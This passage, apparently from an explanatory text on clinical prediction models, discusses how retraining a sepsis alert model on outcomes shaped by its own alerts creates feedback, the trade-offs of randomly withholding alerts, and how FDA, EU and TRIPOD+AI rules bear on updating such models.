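If the hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's outcomes, the model alternates between flagging these patients and missing them. Their risk rises again in the second year, when there are no alerts, so the third version flags them. With 1,000 such patients a year, 200 develop sepsis in the years with alerts and 400 in the years without, an average of 300.

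The hospital could instead hide the alerts for 100 of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random. About 40 of them would develop sepsis, so the hospital would see that the risk without alerts is still well above the 30% alarm threshold. The other 900 would keep their alerts, and 180 of them would develop sepsis. The total would be 220 cases a year, 20 more than if everyone had an alert but 80 fewer than the average with careless retraining.

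Those 20 extra cases are a serious objection, because the hospital would knowingly withhold a useful warning. A smaller group would reduce the harm but make the estimate less certain. With 25 patients, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 30% when the true risk is 40%. The hospital can avoid withholding alerts by recording which patients doctors treated early and including that treatment in the model. The estimate then depends on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others.

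Suppose the hospital also changes its protocol to give early antibiotics routinely, which lowers the risk to 20% with or without an alert. Retraining the model to predict 20% would then be correct. Patients with alerts have the same outcomes in both situations, so only a comparison with patients who had no alert can distinguish the two.

### Regulation and reporting

A company that sells a prediction model as a medical device can't always change it freely. In the United States, a December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Such a plan suits regular recalibration of a discharge model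 better than it suits extending the model to a kind of patient it was never meant for.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation ties a device to the purpose its manufacturer states. Anyone who changes that purpose, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance, can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A hospital that retrains a commercial model on its own patients could therefore become responsible for it. Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. As of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices.

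Approval doesn't guarantee that a model works in a particular hospital. The discharge model had European certification before it was tested in Leiden. De Hond and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither this certification nor FDA approval required evidence about whether a model needed recalibration or retraining elsewhere.

Reporting standards cover some of the information that a hospital needs to judge a protocol change. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, includes the eligibility criteria, the dates of the data, the treatments patients received and how researchers handled those treatments in the analysis. The related guidance for clustered data, meaning data from several hospitals or studies, includes a description of any updates to the model, including those for particular settings. It also repeats earlier advice to measure a model's performance in new data before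 changing the model.

A study can follow this advice and still fail to describe the treatment protocol. As in the high-flow oxygen example, the same written rule can admit different patients once the wards offer more treatments. Readers at another hospital would also need to know which treatments the wards could give and from what date.
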